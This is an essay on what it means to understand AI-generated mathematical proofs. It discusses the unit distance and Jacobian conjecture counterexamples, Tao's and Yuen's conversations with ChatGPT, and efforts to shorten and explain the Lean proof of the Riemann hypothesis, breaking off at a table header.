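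Steiner's criterion has not held up well as a general theory. Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected that whether a proof explains depends on the context, and Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu found a proof in real analysis that mathematicians regard as explanatory but that does not meet the criterion. Marc Lange gave up looking for a single criterion. One of his examples is the theorem about pairs of roots. One can also prove it by algebraic manipulation, but in his view only the proof that exchanges $i$ and $-i$ shows that the theorem's symmetry comes from a symmetry in arithmetic. Otávio Bueno and a co-author question whether the feature Lange picks out is a symmetry.

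Working mathematicians describe what they want from a proof more loosely. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, say that a good proof gives the reader a causal story about which steps do the "heavy lifting", which are new and which are routine. Readers use that story to judge how far the argument would extend to other problems.

There is some evidence that mathematicians would disagree about which proofs are explanatory, which would suggest that explaining is not simply a property of the proof. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, discuss a study in which Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked mathematicians to rate one short proof for its aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. The mathematicians disagreed widely on all four. Inglis and Aberdein did not ask directly whether the proof was explanatory, but the disagreement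 is a reason to test what a particular reader can do with a proof before calling the proof explanatory.

The philosopher Yehuda Rav put more weight on what mathematicians can take from a proof and use elsewhere. In 1999 he imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could decide any mathematical problem typed into it. Enayat (2026) applies the idea to AI in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. With PYTHIAGORA, mathematicians would know which statements are true but would lose the methods, constructions and connections that they now get from proofs. Today's AI systems do better because they also supply a proof, but somebody still has to extract the method from it.

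### Reusing the unit distance proof

OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture shows how this can work. Erdős's construction is a square grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, $1+64$ and $16+49$, so each point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, such as those 1 across and 8 up or 4 across and 7 up. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ makes these distances 1. This gives about 8 unit distances per point, since each distance is shared by two points. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, but they need larger grids, so the number of unit distances grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

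The new construction takes a grid in a space of $2f$ dimensions and projects part of it onto the plane. In the version by Alon and colleagues, the resulting set has at most $B^f$ points and, apart from a factor of 2, at least $A^f$ unit distances. Here $A$ and $B$ do not depend on $f$. If $A$ is larger than $B$, then $n$ points have at least about

$$n^{\log A/\log B}$$

unit distances, and the exponent stays the same distance above 1 as $f$ grows. The number theory supplies grids with $A > B$ in higher and higher dimensions. A reader who knows this can see what each part of the proof is for, even without being able to check the number theory.

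OpenAI's proof showed only that some exponent above 1 works. Alon and colleagues chose simple values for their version and got an exponent of about $1 + 6\times10^{-38}$. That disproves the conjecture, but this exponent gives twice as many unit distances as points only when the number of points has about $5\times10^{36}$ digits. The same month, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised the exponent to 1.014114. Ignoring a constant factor, the new exponent gives twice as many at about $2\times10^{21}$ points. The best known upper bound is $4/3$, so the gap is still large.

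To get this improvement, Sawin sharpened every step of the argument. For example, the model's proof requires certain primes to factor as far as they can in every number field it uses. Sawin allowed them to factor a little less, which makes suitable fields much easier to find. He also replaced the class number, which works against the construction, with a smaller quantity that serves the same purpose. His paper is about as long as OpenAI's, so the improvement did not require a much more complicated proof.

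Sawin could also explain why the method would probably fail on a related problem, which asks how few different distances $n$ points can have between them. In his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, he works out how much number fields would help. Each suitable prime improves the count by a factor only slightly above 1, which is too little to offset the loss from finding fields with enough such primes. By the tests in the table, Sawin saw why the method works and could reuse it.

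A new theorem that builds on a proof is good evidence of a person's understanding only if that person worked out how to adapt the method. Sawin suggests that a computer search for better values of the numbers he chose could raise the exponent further. Such a search might give a new result, but a person could run it without knowing why the method works. In July, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applied the number-field method to another geometric problem. Its author credits GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive new idea, which improved an exponent from $4/5$ to $2/3$, the best possible value.

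### Hard cases

A reader can check every line of a proof and still not know why anyone would have tried it. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians whom OpenAI asked to check the unit distance proof, soon convinced himself that it was correct. But experts had good reasons not to try its approach. As Sawin explains in the paper by Alon and colleagues, the obvious generalization replaces Erdős's grid with one from another fixed number field, and this gives essentially Erdős's bound whichever field is used. Nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

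Timothy Gowers suggests measuring this kind of difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find the proof. His first hints are to look for a counterexample and to generalize the grid. Sawin added the hint to let the degree of the fields grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspects that the full list is fairly short. Someone who needed every hint may still understand the finished proof, because the reason for trying an approach is different from the reason it works. Even Alon and colleagues could not tell why the model had built its fields in a more awkward way than necessary, and they used a simpler construction without losing anything. Knowing why experts dismissed a good approach is mainly useful for helping them avoid the same mistake on the next problem.

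Other proofs are too long for one person to follow. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was spread over hundreds of papers long before Axiom formalized it. A community can follow every step of such a proof even if no member can follow all of it, as long as someone can justify each step. As a graduate student, Thurston was suspicious of results that everyone quoted without proof, but when he asked, people could explain them or tell him who could. The community can only rely on those people while they are around. By the time he wrote his essay, he thought few mathematicians still understood foliations as well as specialists had in his student days. Understanding why a method works is also harder to divide among people than checking a proof. If one person understands the first half of a proof and another the second, somebody still has to understand how the halves fit together.

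If nobody has read a correct proof, people can know that the theorem is true and use it in other proofs, but they cannot yet use the proof's method. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to find the ideas that make Wiles's proof important.

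They would probably have had more than that, because they would have known that a proof was possible and could have searched the machine's text for ideas. In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Melanie Matchett Wood makes a similar point about the unit distance problem. She believes that the experts who studied the AI's counterexample could have found one themselves in about the same time if someone had brought them together to look. Without the AI's proof, nobody had a reason to bring them together.

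## Asking a chatbot why an AI-generated result is true

Mathematicians can ask an AI why an AI-generated result is true. Terence Tao did this in July 2026 with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He got an explanation of almost everything about the example, and he published the conversation. In August, Henry Yuen tried the same with OpenAI's proof of a theorem in quantum information, on a problem he had worked on for years, and was left with a list of questions.

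### The counterexample and how to check it

The Jacobian conjecture is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches volume there. If it is not zero, the map is invertible near that point, because no two nearby inputs give the same output. Tao (2026) therefore describes the conjecture, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, as the claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility.

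The conjecture is easy to prove for one variable. A polynomial with a constant, nonzero derivative has the form $ax+b$, and subtracting $b$ and dividing by $a$ undoes it. The claim can fail for functions that are not polynomials. For example, the derivative of $e^x$ is never zero, yet $e^x$ equals 1 at both $0$ and $2\pi i$. The question is still open for polynomials in two variables.

Ludwig Kraus proposed a version of the conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it its present form in 1939, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century. Mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove it, according to a New Scientist passage reprinted in Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*. Levent Alpöge posted a 216-character counterexample on X, thanking Claude Fable 5 "for working during the world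 cup final" and a friend for asking about the conjecture.

The map sends $(x,y,z)$ to $(F_1,F_2,F_3)$, where

$$F_1=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),$$

$$F_2=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),$$

$$F_3=2x-3x^2y-x^3z.$$

Three points have the same image, so the map has no inverse. The first is $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$. Since $x=y=0$ there, every term except the $z$ in $F_1$ is zero, and the image is $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$.

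The second point is $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$. Here $xy=-\tfrac32$, so $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, and

$$F_1=-\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{13}{2}+\tfrac94\cdot\tfrac14=-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14,$$

$$F_2=-\tfrac32+3\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{13}{2}-3\cdot\tfrac94\cdot\tfrac12=-\tfrac{12}{8}+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0,$$

$$F_3=2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0.$$

The third point, $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, is the second with the signs of $x$ and $y$ reversed. This doesn't change $F_1$, because $xy$ and $y^2$ stay the same. It changes the sign of every term in $F_2$ and $F_3$, so both remain 0.

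The determinant takes longer to work out by hand. Near the origin the map is almost $(z,y,2x)$, which swaps two coordinates and doubles one, so the determinant there is $-2$. To show that it is $-2$ everywhere, one has to write out the nine derivatives and expand the determinant, and all the terms that contain a variable cancel. A computer algebra program does this at once.

None of this suggests why such a map should exist. Tao wrote that it looks like "a massive miracle" and supported this by counting coefficients. The three formulas have degree 7, so the determinant could have had degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and all of them have to be zero for the determinant to be constant. Three general polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so a blind search had little chance of success.

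### Tao's explanation

By July 21, two days after the announcement, someone had posted a geometric explanation on X. Tao rewrote it as an exercise, trying to use as little algebraic geometry and as few unexplained coincidences as possible.

The explanation starts from the fact that multiplying polynomials loses information. The product of a linear polynomial $L=as+bt$ and a quadratic one $Q=cs^2+dst+et^2$ is a cubic. Someone who sees only the cubic can usually split it into three linear factors but cannot tell which of them was $L$, so three different pairs $(L,Q)$ give the same product.

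For example, the three points above all map to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. In Tao's coordinates, this image represents the cubic $s^2t-\tfrac14t^3$, which factors as $t(s-\tfrac12t)(s+\tfrac12t)$. Each point corresponds to one choice of linear factor.

| Point $(x,y,z)$ | Linear factor $L$ | Quadratic factor $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ | $t$ | $s^2-\tfrac14t^2$ |
| $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ | $s-\tfrac12t$ | $t(s+\tfrac12t)$ |
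| $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ | $-(s+\tfrac12t)$ | $-t(s-\tfrac12t)$ |

The formula also becomes readable. The linear factor $L$ for a point $(x,y,z)$ is $xs+(1+xy)t$, which explains why $1+xy$ appears repeatedly. $F_1$ is the coefficient of $t^3$ in the product $LQ$, while $F_2$ and $F_3$ are twice the coefficients of $st^2$ and $s^3$. The remaining coefficient, of $s^2t$, is always 1.

Tao then needs the map to be reversible near each point. He requires the resultant of $L$ and $Q$, which is $a^2e-abd+b^2c$, to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when the two polynomials share a factor, so this condition keeps the root of $L$ apart from the roots of $Q$. If the coefficients change slightly, the roots move slightly, and one can still tell which root of the product belongs to $L$. The condition also prevents the trivial ambiguity of rescaling the factors, because doubling $L$ and halving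 $Q$ leaves the product unchanged but doubles the resultant.

Multiplication is now reversible near every pair and three-to-one overall, as a counterexample requires. But the conjecture concerns maps from ordinary three-dimensional space. Each of Tao's pairs has five coefficients and satisfies two conditions, that the resultant and the coefficient of $s^2t$ both equal 1. The pairs therefore form a curved three-dimensional surface inside five-dimensional space, and he has to show that polynomial coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$ can flatten it into ordinary three-dimensional space.

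If $a$ is not zero, the two conditions determine $d$ and $e$ from $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $a$ is zero, the conditions become $b^2c=1$ and $bc=1$, so $b=c=1$, and $d$ and $e$ can take any value. Each value of $a$ therefore gives one plane, and Tao shows by calculation that the planes fit together smoothly. Luckily, there is only one solution for $b$ and $c$ at $a=0$. Equations of these degrees can have six, and each additional solution would have added a separate plane.

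Tao could have fixed some other combination of the product's four coefficients instead of the coefficient of $s^2t$. Apart from changes of variable, there are only three kinds of choice, and only one of them gives a surface that flattens out. He wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this remaining coincidence.

### What Tao asked ChatGPT

Tao disclosed at the end of the post that he had used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. The conversation is public under the title *Jacobian Conjecture Counterexample*. *Brute intelligence*, a blog post about what it calls the industrialization of trying stuff, quotes in full two of his questions that illustrate how he worked.

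One of them begins with a symmetry Tao had noticed. Multiplying $x$ by a number $\lambda$, dividing $y$ by $\lambda$ and dividing $z$ by $\lambda^2$ leaves $xy$ unchanged and multiplies the three outputs by $\lambda^{-2}$, $\lambda^{-1}$ and $\lambda$. Tao told ChatGPT that this seemed to collapse the three-dimensional determinant into "a sort of twisted 2d jacobian". He asked whether there was a general theory of such things and why the map used those particular powers.

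The symmetry alone explains most of the seemingly miraculous cancellation. The rescaling does not change the determinant, so the determinant can only contain terms that the rescaling leaves unchanged, such as $xy$ and $x^2z$. This accounts for all but 36 of the 1,329 coefficients that have to vanish. The factorization explains the powers that Tao asked about. Replacing $s$ by $\lambda s$ multiplies the coefficients of $s^3$, $s^2t$, $st^2$ and $t^3$ by $\lambda^3$, $\lambda^2$, $\lambda$ and 1. Dividing by $\lambda^2$, to keep the coefficient of $s^2t$ at 1, leaves $\lambda$, 1, $\lambda^{-1}$ and $\lambda^{-2}$.

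Tao's other question was about an argument that starts in five dimensions, with a map that takes the five coefficients of $L$ and $Q$ to the four coefficients of their product together with the resultant. The determinant of this larger map is, up to sign, the square of the resultant. Tao could see why it had such a simple form, but not why the determinant stayed simple after setting two of the outputs to 1 and eliminating two of the variables. He had expected a Schur complement, the matrix that usually results from eliminating variables in this way.

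The five-dimensional determinant is the product of two smaller ones. One is for the eliminated variables and equals $x^3$. The other is for the Schur complement and is the three-dimensional determinant that Tao wanted. Since the resultant is 1, the three-dimensional determinant must be $1/x^3$, up to sign, in the coordinates $a$, $b$ and $c$. Changing to the coordinates that flatten the surface multiplies this by $x^3$, so the reader can see that the result is constant without the 1,329 cancellations.

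Tao's questions made it hard for ChatGPT to be vague. He said what he had noticed and what he had expected to find, and he could check any reply by calculating. He corrected ChatGPT, and it qualified or corrected some of his suggestions. About halfway through, Tao switched to the paid Pro version. He asked it to keep looking for a geometric explanation of why the surface flattens out, without coordinates or constructions that seem to come from nowhere. His blog post proves that step with coordinates.

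The post is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can explain an AI-generated result by itself. The geometric explanation Tao reworked came from someone on X, and in his disclosure he credits ChatGPT only with discussion and checking. The post is better evidence that a chatbot can help a strong mathematician quickly take an explanation apart and rebuild it in familiar terms.

*Brute intelligence* compares Tao's conversation with one by Dmitry Rybin, a mathematician and startup founder who used ChatGPT to disprove a different conjecture the same week. Rybin opened with "You should do a breakthrough" and then sent three more messages telling the model to continue until it had a complete counterexample. None of the messages contained a mathematical idea. Encouragement may be enough for this kind of search because the model can test whether each candidate is a counterexample. It has no such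 test for whether an explanation satisfies Tao, so he had to keep telling it what was missing.

The result may also be missing from a chatbot's training data. A couple of days after Alpöge's post, John Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) quotes Claude's reply that the premise was wrong and the conjecture was still open. Claude had found the counterexample, but its training data predated the discovery. When the result is a one-line formula, the user can easily fix this by pasting it in and asking the model to check it.

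### Yuen and the proof of quantum parallel repetition

OpenAI's ten results arrived at the start of August, and for Yuen they were more personal than the Jacobian conjecture, which he had not heard of until it fell. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), written on August 2, he picks out several of the ten that he cared about deeply:

- New circuit lower bounds, which are proofs that a computation needs at least a certain number of elementary operations.
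- A simple example of a non-sofic group. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate its multiplication as closely as one likes, and mathematicians had not known whether every group was.
- A proof that the closest vector problem is hard even to solve approximately. The problem is to find the point of a regular grid, usually in many dimensions, that lies nearest to a given target. The new proof does without the kind of unproved assumption Yuen had thought necessary.
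- An exponential bound for quantum parallel repetition, a problem on which Yuen had spent a couple of years as a graduate student.

Parallel repetition is about games in which two players cooperate but cannot communicate. In one such game, a referee gives Alice and Bob a random bit each, 0 or 1. Each must name one of the two players and state that player's bit. They win if they name the same player and both state the bit correctly. Whichever player they name, the other has to guess that player's bit, so they win at most half the time.

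If the referee plays two rounds at once and hands out all the bits together, the players can win both rounds half the time, rather than the quarter one might expect. This is as often as they can win a single round. They agree to name Alice in the first round and Bob in the second. Alice guesses that Bob's second bit is the same as her first, and Bob guesses that Alice's first bit is the same as his second. Both guesses are right or both are wrong, so the players win both rounds or lose both.

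Ran Raz proved that, for any game the players cannot win with certainty, their chance of winning every round nevertheless falls exponentially with enough rounds. In the quantum version, the players share entangled particles, which help them coordinate. In 2016 Yuen proved that their chance still falls, but only at a polynomial rate. To illustrate the difference with invented rates, a chance of $1/n$ is 1 in 100 after 100 rounds, while a chance of $0.9^n$ is about 1 in 38,000. Yuen always meant to return to the exponential version, and a month before OpenAI's announcement he tried GPT-5.5 on it without much progress.

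OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped. Arguments of this type usually suppose that the players win all the rounds too often, then use their strategy to win a single round more often than is possible. To do this, each player must adjust their half of the shared quantum state to suit the question they received, without knowing the other player's question. Yuen identifies the crux of the new proof as a particular Uhlmann transformation, an adjustment that aligns the different states. OpenAI's paper introduces it in Section 4 without special emphasis, after a long account of the standard setup. OpenAI also released a document of the model's reasoning, but Yuen found "a leap of intuition" at the decisive point there too.

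He thought it might take him an afternoon to check the calculations, and there was a Lean proof in any case. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT about other things, and afterwards he still could not answer these questions:

- Why would this approach have made sense in the first place?
- Is there a broader theory in which it would have been the obvious thing to try?
- What else can the same techniques prove?
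- What does the proof tell us about quantum information or operator theory?

He found the replies frustrating, partly because they mixed the vocabularies of physicists, operator algebraists and quantum information theorists. He suspected that operator theorists and functional analysts already knew most of the tricks in the proof, and in his post he asked to hear from anyone who found the calculations familiar. If he is right, people in neighbouring fields already had most of the explanation he wanted, and ChatGPT failed to give it to him.

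### Why the two conversations went differently

Tao was working with three lines of algebra, so he could test anything ChatGPT told him within minutes, and a wrong explanation would soon have produced a wrong coefficient. Yuen had a whole research paper, and if a chatbot tells him that the key step belongs to a wider theory, he has to learn much of that theory before he can tell whether the remark is useful.

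The difference probably arose mainly because Tao already had a geometric explanation and could ask ChatGPT to fill gaps in it, while Yuen was asking for an explanation from scratch. Knowledge of the subject does not explain the difference, because Yuen had proved the theorem that OpenAI's proof builds on, whereas Tao is an analyst who in his post replaced the standard algebraic tools with methods from analysis.

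The kind of question also seems to matter. Tao's case is useful for comparing questions because the person and the example stay the same. A calculation can confirm the answers to his questions about the powers of $\lambda$ and the Schur complement. But it can't confirm an answer to his request for a natural geometric reason why the surface flattens out, which is much closer to what Yuen asked. That reason is also the one point Tao leaves unexplained in his post.

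Two conversations are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed. Yuen described his hour with ChatGPT but did not include the transcript, so nobody else can judge whether more specific prompts would have helped. He also wrote within days of seeing the paper and expected to understand it better with time.

A third result, from the same week as Yuen's post, came with the kind of explanation that might have helped him. The Heil–Ramanathan–Topiwala (HRT) conjecture is about adding copies of a function that are shifted in time or frequency. If you shift a sine wave by half a period and add the original, the sum is zero everywhere. But a sine wave goes on forever, and the conjecture says that no finite number of shifted copies can cancel like this if the function is nonzero and its square has a finite integral. Faulhuber, Petersen, van Velthoven and Voigtlaender refuted it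 with AI assistance, using 12 shifted copies of a smooth function that dies away quickly. They wrote the final arguments by hand and included a readable overview, a discussion of their methods and earlier work, and independent numerical checks.

Tao had once tried the problem briefly, and in *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026) he could say at once how the new example fits with known results. Earlier theorems had ruled out a counterexample with three or fewer copies, with all the shifts on a regular grid, or with a function that decays fast enough. The new one has 12 copies, 11 of them with shifts on a single grid, and its function decays quickly but not quite fast enough to be ruled out, so it lies only just outside the known results. Yuen could not get this sort of context from ChatGPT, and in the HRT case the human authors had put much of it in the paper.

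## Explaining the Riemann hypothesis proof with AI

The mathematicians who refuted the HRT conjecture explained their counterexample in the same paper. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no paper, so other people had to explain it, and most of them used AI. By early December 2026 they could show clearly how the hypothesis follows from one inequality about prime numbers, but they found it much harder to explain why the inequality is true.

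### The hypothesis

Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, offers an introduction for readers with no background, which Claude Fable 5.2 wrote. It starts with the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

When $s$ is 2, the terms add up to $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler discovered that the same function is also a product, with one factor for each prime:

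$$\zeta(s)=\frac{1}{1-2^{-s}}\times\frac{1}{1-3^{-s}}\times\frac{1}{1-5^{-s}}\times\cdots$$

The two expressions agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Facts about $\zeta$ are therefore also facts about the primes.

The sum is finite only when $s$ is greater than 1, but mathematicians extend $\zeta$ in a standard way to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on, for reasons that are well understood. It is also zero at infinitely many other points, the first of them near $\tfrac12+14.13i$. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these other zeros have real part $\tfrac12$.

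This matters for counting primes. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the usual estimate, called the logarithmic integral, is too high by about 130. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the estimate for the primes up to $x$ is off by less than $\sqrt{x}\,\log x/(8\pi)$ when $x$ is at least 2,657. This bound is about 550 when $x$ is one million and about 1.1 million when $x$ is one trillion, which is small compared with the 37.6 billion primes in that range. Zeros with a real part larger than 1/2 would lead to much larger errors.

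### Why the proof came without a paper

Alpöge released the Lean files on November 20 with a four-page announcement. He had also generated a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, whose first theorem began with the observation that a number other than $\tfrac12$ is either larger or smaller than $\tfrac12$. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that it would be "obviously inappropriate" to post such an "unreadable travesty".

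Alpöge also admitted that he was releasing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. For example, he knew little about the automorphic forms that much of the proof relies on. He promised to learn the argument and write it up properly.

The following Monday, Alpöge wrote on X that the 250,000 pages had been a joke. He had assumed that nothing he produced would be readable anyway, so he had used the Lean code to make the document as long as possible. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that most of the argument would probably turn out to be unnecessary, so even 60,000 pages is a poor guide to how long a proof has to be.

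Brian Conrad, a number theorist whose former student Alessandro Masullo had a rival proof released the same day, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof one did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. Persiflage argues that Conrad's objection comes from a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it. In the same few days, Kevin Buzzard remarked that nobody yet knew why the theorem was true. Persiflage is cheerful about this: "Now the work on RH can begin."

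Events mostly support Persiflage, since every explanation described below started from the released files. But Alpöge could also have waited a week before publishing. Colleagues at Anthropic posted their much shorter version only five days after his, so the delay could have spared many people the effort of working through the first one.

### Reading and shortening the code

The original archive was hard to read even for people who know Lean. Only one of its more than 175,000 files contained comments, according to Jay's (2026) report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the archive, uses a classifier to sort the files by area of mathematics. The classifier's result matched a language model's reading of a file only about half the time, so a newcomer could not rely on these tools to identify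 a file's subject.

The names in the code could mislead people too. A critic, Nielsen, followed the proof back from its final theorem and found that one geometric condition was defined as `True`, so anything would satisfy it. Nielsen concluded that the proof was an empty tautology. Schiller (2026) responded in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* by tracing all 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items on which the final theorem depends. Nielsen was right that the empty condition is among them, but Schiller found no later step that takes any information from it.

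This is logically harmless. Suppose a certificate for the equation $5=2+3$ has two fields, one with a proof of the equation and one with a proof of `True`. The second field adds nothing, but the equation is still proved. Schiller's audit therefore answers the logical objection, but it also shows that a reader could spend days on an impressive-sounding part of the code that the proof doesn't need.

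Volunteers in a public project called rh-trim tried to cut the archive down and found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including established theories that nobody had formalized in Lean before. The volunteers used software to delete code that the final theorems did not use, but they could remove at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

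Luke Sernau's group succeeded because it rewrote the proof instead of deleting parts of it. The group published two editions, so both reported lengths, 76,000 and 300,000 lines, are correct.

| | Compact edition | Readable edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 76,000 | about 300,000 |
| All lines, with comments and blanks | 113,000 | 477,000 |
| Files | 792 | 801 |
| Purpose | The shortest possible code | Clearer structure, with documentation and a reading guide |

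Estimates of how much shorter the proof became also vary. Jay reports a cut of 99.56%, from 17.4 million lines in the original to the 76,000 lines of code. Sernau counted about 15 million lines in the original, probably because he left out blank lines. By his count, even the readable edition is about 50 times shorter.

The new version also takes far less computing to check. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud server. An ordinary machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build the new one in one to two hours, if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib.

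The shortened proof passed the same checks as the original, so readers don't have to take any logical step on trust. But it is more useful as a starting point for an explanation than as an explanation, and the compact edition in particular gives up clarity to be shorter. People who wanted to know how the proof works still had to turn it into mathematics they could follow.

### From an inequality to the hypothesis

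Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), breaks the proof into 14 components and links 107 definitions and theorems to the Lean code. It presents the argument as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate concerns a weighted sum over primes and their powers:

$$G(y)=\sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n}-1\right)-y\log y+(1+\gamma)y.$$

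Here $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$, and zero otherwise, and $\gamma$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The remaining terms subtract the growth expected on average. If $y$ is 10, only 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute to the sum, which comes to about 9.114. The expected value is 7.254, so $G(10)$ is about 1.861.

Every zero of $\zeta$ adds a wave to $G$. If the zero has real part $\beta$, the height of its wave grows like $y^\beta$. When every $\beta$ is $\tfrac12$, the waves together move $G(y)$ no more than roughly $0.046\sqrt{y}$ away from $\log 2\pi$ (about 1.838). At $y=10$ this allows a difference of about 0.15, and the actual difference is 0.023. Naskręcki plots the same comparison for $y$ up to ten million.

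Suppose some zero had real part 0.6. Its wave would eventually be much taller than $\sqrt{y}$, and would push $G$ far up in one half of each cycle and far down in the other. The proof can therefore rule out such a zero by showing that $G$ never rises much above $\sqrt{y}$, without limiting how far $G$ can fall.

Waves from different zeros can overlap and hide one another's peaks. The proof deals with this by using the Mellin transform, which turns each zero into a separate pole, a point where the transform becomes infinite. It also adds several related prime sums together with positive weights, so that the contributions of a zero cannot cancel. For this combined sum, the inequality is

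$$G_P(x)\le x^{1/2+9\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be any small positive number.

The inequality only has to be proved for $x$ in windows that run from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, as long as there are such windows beyond any given point. If $Y$ is 10,000, for instance, the window ends at one million.

The last step uses a symmetry of $\zeta$. If there were a zero with real part 0.4, there would also be one with real part 0.6. So once the proof has excluded every zero to the right of $\tfrac12$, it has also excluded those to the left.

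This part of the proof is now easy to understand well enough to predict what happens if a condition changes. For example, if someone could prove the inequality only with $x^{0.7}$ on the right, the same reasoning would exclude zeros with real part above 0.7 and leave open whether there are any between 0.5 and 0.7. Naskręcki also had the computer check these steps separately, with the inequality as an assumption, so people can study them without knowing anything about the other 14 million lines or so.

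### Why the inequality might be true

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969. Stepanov worked on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite number systems, and he needed an upper limit on the number of solutions such an equation can have. He constructed a polynomial that is not zero everywhere but vanishes repeatedly at each solution. If the polynomial has degree 600, it has at most 600 zeros, counting repeated ones, so if it vanishes 20 times at every solution, there are at most 30 solutions.

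This repetition is called multiplicity, and the bound would be useless without it. A polynomial vanishes at least twice at a point if both it and its derivative are zero there. But whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody could apply Stepanov's idea directly to ordinary primes.

Divisibility can do a similar job, as a simple example shows. The product of the numbers from 1 to 10 is

$$10!=3{,}628{,}800=2^8\cdot 3^4\cdot 5^2\cdot 7.$$

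Any positive whole number divisible by all these prime powers is at least 3,628,800. So if you can construct a nonzero number and prove both that high powers of many primes divide it and that it is not very large, you have shown that there cannot be too many of those primes. As with $G$, this gives only an upper bound on a sum over primes.

On October 9, six weeks before the release, Alpöge and Claude had numbers with the right kind of divisibility. The numbers come from repeatedly differentiating a theta function, an infinite sum with many symmetries. After a suitable rescaling, the $a$-th derivative at zero is divisible by certain primes $p$ about $a/p$ times. Factorials behave similarly. For example, 7 divides $100!$ sixteen times, and $100/7$ is a little over 14. The sum in $G$ gives a prime $p$ a similar weight, about $y/p$.

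The primes for which this works are called inert. Rubinstein works out the simplest case in full, the lemniscate, which is a curve shaped like a figure eight. The relevant number system consists of the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are integers. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals $(2+i)(2-i)$. But 3 and 7 do not split into smaller factors, so they are inert.

The full proof needs much more divisibility than one theta function provides, so it uses theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a function with a large group of symmetries, into another with a different group. In Alpöge's account, each lift imitates another degree of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to $X$, Claude suggested applying about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts in succession, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to one million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

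*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) organizes the rest of the argument around two estimates, an upper bound for the covolume of a lattice and a lower bound for a determinant. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and its covolume is the volume of one cell. Since the square of a covolume is itself a determinant, the two bounds resemble the two facts in the factorial example, that a number cannot be too large and that its prime factors force it to be fairly large.

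Between these estimates, Liu uses Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of the roots of equations, and bounds on objects called Selmer groups. The comparison with factorials is no longer much help here, because it shows why an argument of this kind limits the primes from above, but not why a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts is accurate enough to bring the exponent down to $\tfrac12$.

### Where the explanations rely on the Lean proof

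The AI-assisted explanations differ greatly in length, but the arithmetic behind the inequality is difficult for all of them.

| Explanation | People and AI | Length | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
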